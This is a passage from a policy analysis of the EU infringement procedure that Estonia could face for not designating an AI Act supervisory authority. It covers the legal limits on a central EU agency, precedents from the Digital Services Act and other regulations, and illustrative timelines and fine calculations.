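Estonia cannot start this process alone, because the Commission would have to propose the amendment. The Parliament and the Council would then have to adopt it. In the Council, adoption normally requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Even if Finland agreed with Pakosta, which is not clear from the November letter, the two countries would need the support of at least 13 others.

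#### Legal limits on a new EU agency

The EU can use Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU to create agencies that help its internal market work. The same article is the main legal basis of the AI Act. But the EU cannot give an agency unlimited discretion. In the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use must remain open to review. Otherwise, people whom the treaties did not put in charge could make policy.

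The Court applied this less strictly in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged a law that let the EU's securities agency ban short selling (betting that prices will fall) in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because the law set precise conditions for using it and courts could review the agency's decisions.

An AI agency could therefore probably investigate companies, order them to withdraw products and impose fines, if the law clearly defined when it could do so. It would be harder to let the agency decide broad questions, such as which new uses of AI should count as high-risk. The judgments are less of an obstacle to a larger AI Office, because the Office is part of the Commission, which gets its powers from the treaties. The ECB is not a simple precedent, because Article 127(6) of the same treaty specifically allows the Council to give it tasks in banking supervision, and there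 is no such article for AI.

The EU must also respect subsidiarity, the principle that it should act only where states cannot achieve a goal well enough themselves. Supporters of a central body could point out that 16 states were still late in November 2026. Opponents could reply that the other 11 had complied, and that the late states were delayed mostly because they had not made decisions in time, which does not show that they are unable to supervise.

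#### How long it would take

Earlier cases give a rough idea of how long an EU supervisor could take to set up. The ECB began supervising banks just over two years after the Commission proposed it, during a financial crisis that made governments hurry. The Commission proposed the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, and the authority is due to begin direct supervision in 2028.

If the Commission proposed an AI authority in February 2027, when EU leaders next discuss AI, it would start work in spring 2029 if it followed the ECB's timeline for banking supervision, or in about 2033 if it followed the anti-money-laundering authority's. Either way, it would start after the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027.

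Enlarging the AI Office could be faster. The omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, so a similar amendment could be ready in late 2027, although the Office would still have to hire people after that. This estimate is optimistic because the omnibus was a fairly narrow bill with a deadline that most governments wanted to meet. The Commission has also shown no sign of preparing such a proposal.

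### Why Estonia still has to name an authority

Member states have to follow the existing text of an EU regulation until an amendment takes effect, even if one has been proposed. In this case, nobody has proposed an amendment.

The Commission's omnibus proposal did not itself postpone the high-risk rules, so governments had to hurry to adopt the amendment before the rules' original start date.

Pakosta did not present central supervision as a reason to stop the national work. But a ministry that expects the EU to take over supervision may be less willing to spend money and political effort on an Estonian authority.

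Estonia can limit that risk by giving the work to an existing body, such as AKI or the Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority (TTJA). If the EU later centralised supervision, Estonia would not have to close a new agency, and the officials who had gained experience could move to the joint teams or continue with the cases that remained national.

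## What the Commission can do if Estonia does not act

The Commission's main tool is the infringement procedure, in which it first presses a government in writing and can then take it to the EU's Court of Justice. It cannot appoint an Estonian authority itself or fine Estonia by its own decision. On its web page about national authorities, the Commission warns that it may open an infringement procedure against a state that missed the August 2025 deadline. By early December 2026, it had apparently not done so against any state.

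### From informal contact to a first judgment

Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the stages of an infringement procedure. The Commission decides whether and when to start one, and a member of the European Parliament such as Lagodinsky can only ask it to.

The Commission often begins with informal contact, which it calls a pre-infringement dialogue. In its April policy paper, *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Commission promised to hold more of these dialogues about the single market where a quick solution is realistic. It can skip them if a breach is serious and well documented. Its criticism of Estonia in November was probably part of this informal stage.

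The Commission can open the formal procedure by sending Estonia a letter of formal notice, which describes the suspected breach and normally gives the government two months to reply. The Commission now extends this deadline only in very exceptional circumstances, such as an unforeseeable event that prevents a reply. A scheduled election would presumably not justify an extension.

If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it can send a reasoned opinion, which explains why it considers the state in breach and sets another deadline, again usually two months. The state can get one extension of up to three months, but only if it admits the breach and presents a realistic timetable for ending it. The Court judges the situation on the day this second deadline expires. If Estonia adopted a law after that day, the Court could still find a breach, although the Commission often drops a case once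 a state complies.

After that, the Commission can refer the case to the Court. A first judgment only establishes whether the state has broken EU law. As the European Commission (2022) explains in a guide for complainants, the Court cannot annul a national rule or order the state to compensate anyone. The Court could find that Estonia had breached the AI Act, but the Riigikogu would still have to pass the law.

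According to the European Commission, two thirds of infringement cases end after the letter of formal notice, and about 95% end before a referral to the Court of Justice. The cases it closed in 2025 had lasted almost three years on average, and nearly a fifth had lasted more than five years.

In an emergency, the Commission can ask the Court to order interim measures before it rules on a pending case. In 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring one such order about its judges. To get interim measures against Estonia, the Commission would have to show that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. That would be hard to argue because the Commission has tolerated the absence of the authority for 16 months.

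### Why a fine would take a second case

Article 260 of the treaty provides two routes to fines. Under Article 260(2), the Commission must first win a case and then show that the state has not complied with the judgment. It sends another letter of formal notice, considers the reply and can then return to the Court to ask for a fine, without issuing a second reasoned opinion.

Article 260(3) is quicker because the Court can impose a fine in its first judgment. The Commission used this route in July 2026 when it took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court over the EU's cybersecurity directive (NIS2). The *July infringements package* (European Commission, 2026) records that the Commission asked for a lump sum and daily penalties straight away.

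The Commission cannot use that route against Estonia, because it applies only where a state has failed to notify "measures transposing a directive", and the AI Act is a regulation. Estonia does need a national law to make the AI Act work and must notify the Commission of its authorities and penalty rules, but the wording leaves little room to argue that this counts as transposing a directive. In a comparable case in the same July package, the Commission sent ordinary letters of formal notice to Spain, France and Latvia, which had not notified all their penalty rules under the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance (DORA).

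The distinction exists because people may not get the rights in a directive at all if a state does not transpose it, whereas a regulation applies without transposition. But the difference is smaller in practice when nobody can enforce the regulation.

### The Digital Services Act case

The Commission has already taken Estonia through the first stage of this procedure over a very similar duty. The Digital Services Act required each state to name and empower a digital services coordinator by 17 February 2024. On 24 April, the Commission sent letters of formal notice to Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia. According to its page *Digital Services Coordinators*, it chose the states where it expected significant delays. Lacourt (2024) reported in *European Commission sends letter of formal notice to six member states* that Estonia, Poland and Slovakia had not named a coordinator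 at all.

Estonia reacted fairly quickly, giving the role to the Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority (TTJA), which is also an obvious candidate under the AI Act. The Commission wrote to six more states on 25 July, and Golunova (2024), in *Infringement proceedings against six EU member states*, noted that Estonia and Slovakia had by then taken the necessary steps. That suggests Estonia complied within about three months of its letter and five months of the deadline. The case went no further, though Estonia may already have been preparing the change before it received the letter.

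Other states held out longer. In December 2024 the Commission sent reasoned opinions to Belgium, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland, and a first letter to Bulgaria, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on several Member States to designate national DSA coordinator* (2024). On 7 May 2025 it decided to take Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to court. Those were five of the thirteen states that had received letters, a far higher share than usually ends up before the Court.

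Only Poland had still not named a coordinator. According to the Commission's statement, reproduced in *EU refers Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal to court*, the other four had each named one but not given it the necessary powers. None of the five had adopted penalty rules. The Netherlands had received its letter in July 2024 because the competition and consumer authority it had provisionally chosen lacked some of the powers it needed.

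Estonia may have provisionally chosen an authority under the AI Act. Announcing the choice might persuade the Commission to wait, but judging by the Digital Services Act cases, it would not end the breach. To end the breach, Estonia needs a law that gives the authority powers and sets penalties.

### How long the Commission has waited under other laws

The Commission has opened cases over missing authorities or enforcement rules under several other regulations, after very different delays.

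| Regulation | National deadline | First known formal step | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 | Letters to 6 states, April 2024 | 2 months |
| Data Governance Act | 24 September 2023 | Letters to 18 states, May 2024 | 8 months |
| Methane Regulation | 5 February 2025 | Reasoned opinions to 2 states, early 2026 | About a year |
| DORA (penalty rules) | 17 January 2025 | Letters to 3 states, July 2026 | Almost 18 months |
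| Deforestation Regulation | 30 December 2023 | Letters to 4 states, November 2026 | Almost 35 months |
| AI Act | 2 August 2025 | None public by early December 2026 | 16 months so far |

Estonia was also one of the 18 states in the Data Governance Act case, according to Agence Europe. That law regulates data sharing between sectors and countries. SAPO 24 reported that the states had either not named an authority or not shown that their authority had the powers it needed. They had the usual two months to respond.

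The methane case had reached the second stage after about a year. The Brussels Times reported that Bulgaria and Austria had not told the Commission which authority would enforce the methane rules. Both countries were also among the six that had not chosen an authority under the AI Act by November 2026.

Sixteen months without a formal step is therefore long compared with the Digital Services Act, but under the Deforestation Regulation the Commission did not act on missing authorities for almost three years. That law may be the better comparison, because the EU had postponed its main duties for companies more than once, much as it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

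### A possible timeline for Estonia

The following timeline is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the Commission sends Estonia a letter in late January 2027 and that Estonia never complies. The dates up to the referral follow the pace of Poland's case under the Digital Services Act.

| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2027 | Letter of formal notice | Assumption |
| Late March 2027 | Estonia's reply due | Usual two months |
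| September 2027 | Reasoned opinion | Almost eight months after the letter, as for Poland |
| November 2027 | Second reply due | Usual two months |
| February 2028 | Decision to go to court | Almost five months after the opinion, as for Poland |
| September 2029 | First judgment | About a year and a half |
| March 2030 | Letter about the judgment | About six months |
| September 2030 | Second referral, with a request for a fine | Assumption |
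| March 2032 | Second judgment and fine | A year and a half |

The later dates are rougher estimates. The Court registered cases against Belgium and Hungary in 2024. The Belgian case ended in June 2025 and the Hungarian one in January 2026, so the estimate of a year and a half for each judgment may be slightly too long. After the judgments, the Commission took 13 months to write to Belgium about its failure to comply fully, but less than six months to write to Hungary.

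Estonia would have to delay for a very long time to reach the last step in this table. If its law takes effect in July 2027, the earliest realistic date, the case would probably end before a reasoned opinion. Even if the law were delayed until January 2028, it would take effect before the referral. Estonia would then miss the November deadline, but it could ask for the three-month extension, and by then it should have a bill to show the Commission.

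The first reply would fall due a few weeks after the March election. An outgoing government would probably have to write it, and could hardly promise when the next government would act.

### How large a fine could be

The Commission proposes the amount of a fine and the Court decides. The proposal normally has two parts: a lump sum for the time the state has already failed to comply with the first judgment, and a daily penalty that runs from the second judgment until it does comply. The Commission's method, which dates from 2023, uses these formulas:

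- Daily penalty = €3,560 × seriousness × duration × n
- Lump sum = €1,190 × seriousness × n × number of days

Seriousness is a number from 1 to 20 that reflects the importance of the rules and the effects of the breach. Duration is a number from 1 to 3 that rises by 0.1 for each month between the first judgment and the second referral. The n factor represents the state's ability to pay. Since 2025 it has depended only on the size of the state's economy, and an average member state would have a factor of 1.

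The European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026) lists Estonia's factor as 0.06 and gives the two euro amounts used in the formulas. Germany's factor is 6.49. The minimum lump sum for Estonia is €199,000.

In the timeline above, 12 months pass between the first judgment and the second referral, so the duration factor is 1.2. About 912 days pass between the two judgments. With a seriousness of 5, a fairly low value chosen only for this example, the calculation is:

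- Daily penalty: €3,560 × 5 × 1.2 × 0.06 = about €1,282, or €468,000 a year
- Lump sum: €1,190 × 5 × 0.06 × 912 = about €326,000

The Commission might well consider the breach more serious than that, and the result changes accordingly.

| Seriousness | Daily penalty | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €256 | €199,000 (the minimum) |
| 5 | €1,282 | €326,000 |
| 10 | €2,563 | €651,000 |
| 20 | €5,126 | €1.3 million |

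All these figures would be out of date by 2030, because the Commission adjusts them every year for inflation and economic growth. It also announced in April 2026 that it would calculate fines more strictly. In a second case, the Court can impose a higher fine than the Commission proposes, and it has done so in recent years.

Still, the penalties would put little financial pressure on Estonia. At a seriousness of 5, Germany would pay about €138,600 a day for the same breach. Even at the maximum seriousness, a year of daily penalties would cost Estonia about €1.9 million. Slovakia has budgeted more than four times as much for its AI and data supervision in 2027. An Estonian authority would presumably cost less, but the fine might still not worry a government that looked only at the budget. The embarrassment of a court case is probably a stronger incentive for a country proud of its digital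 state.

### No sign of a case under the AI Act so far

The Commission announces its main infringement decisions in regular packages. The package of 8 July 2026 listed only the four cybersecurity referrals under the digital economy. Elsewhere, it included a letter to Estonia about the EU's rules on working conditions.

The next relevant package came out on 19 November, the day after ERR reported the Commission's criticism. Estonia received a letter of formal notice that day, but it was about road tolls. According to Adevărul's *România, avertizată de Comisia Europeană în privința taxelor rutiere*, Estonia had not fully written a revised EU directive on tolls into its law.

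Bulgaria would have been a likely target for a first AI Act case. 24 Chasa's *Еврокомисията започна две нови наказателни процедури срещу България* lists the three decisions Bulgaria received in the November package, on payment fraud, seasonal workers and deforestation, none of them about the AI Act. The packages cover only selected decisions, and the rest are in the Commission's register, so the Commission could have sent a letter without a press notice. But the first case under such a prominent law would probably have made the news.

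### Why the Commission might hold back

The number of late states is not a very convincing reason for the Commission to hold back, because it could write to all of them, as it wrote to 18 states over the Data Governance Act. In 2025 it opened 370 procedures over late directives. With 16 states late in November 2026, however, it would find it hard to justify a case against Estonia alone, since it has promised to treat states equally.

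The Commission may prefer to wait because several states are close to complying. Slovakia's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so a letter sent in December would be out of date almost immediately. This argument is weaker for Estonia, which has not published a bill. The Commission says it uses informal dialogue where it expects a quick solution, and a solution at "the beginning of the next Riigikogu's term" would not be especially quick.

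Another reason is that a government taken to court could have pointed to the Commission's late guidelines on high-risk systems and to the omnibus negotiations, though neither is a legal defence. Germany had suggested a pause before any legal action. This reason is much weaker now that the negotiations have ended.

National authorities should already be enforcing the bans and the transparency duties, but the Commission may also think that little depends on those authorities until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. Its handling of the Deforestation Regulation is consistent with that view.

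A letter would take the Commission little effort, and in 2024 one was apparently enough to get Estonia to act within months. It would also give the justice ministry a deadline to show the other ministries and the next coalition. If the Commission wants an Estonian authority in place before the high-risk rules apply, it would be sensible to send the letter in early 2027. At the pace of the Polish case, a letter sent next autumn would not lead to a reasoned opinion until mid-2028.
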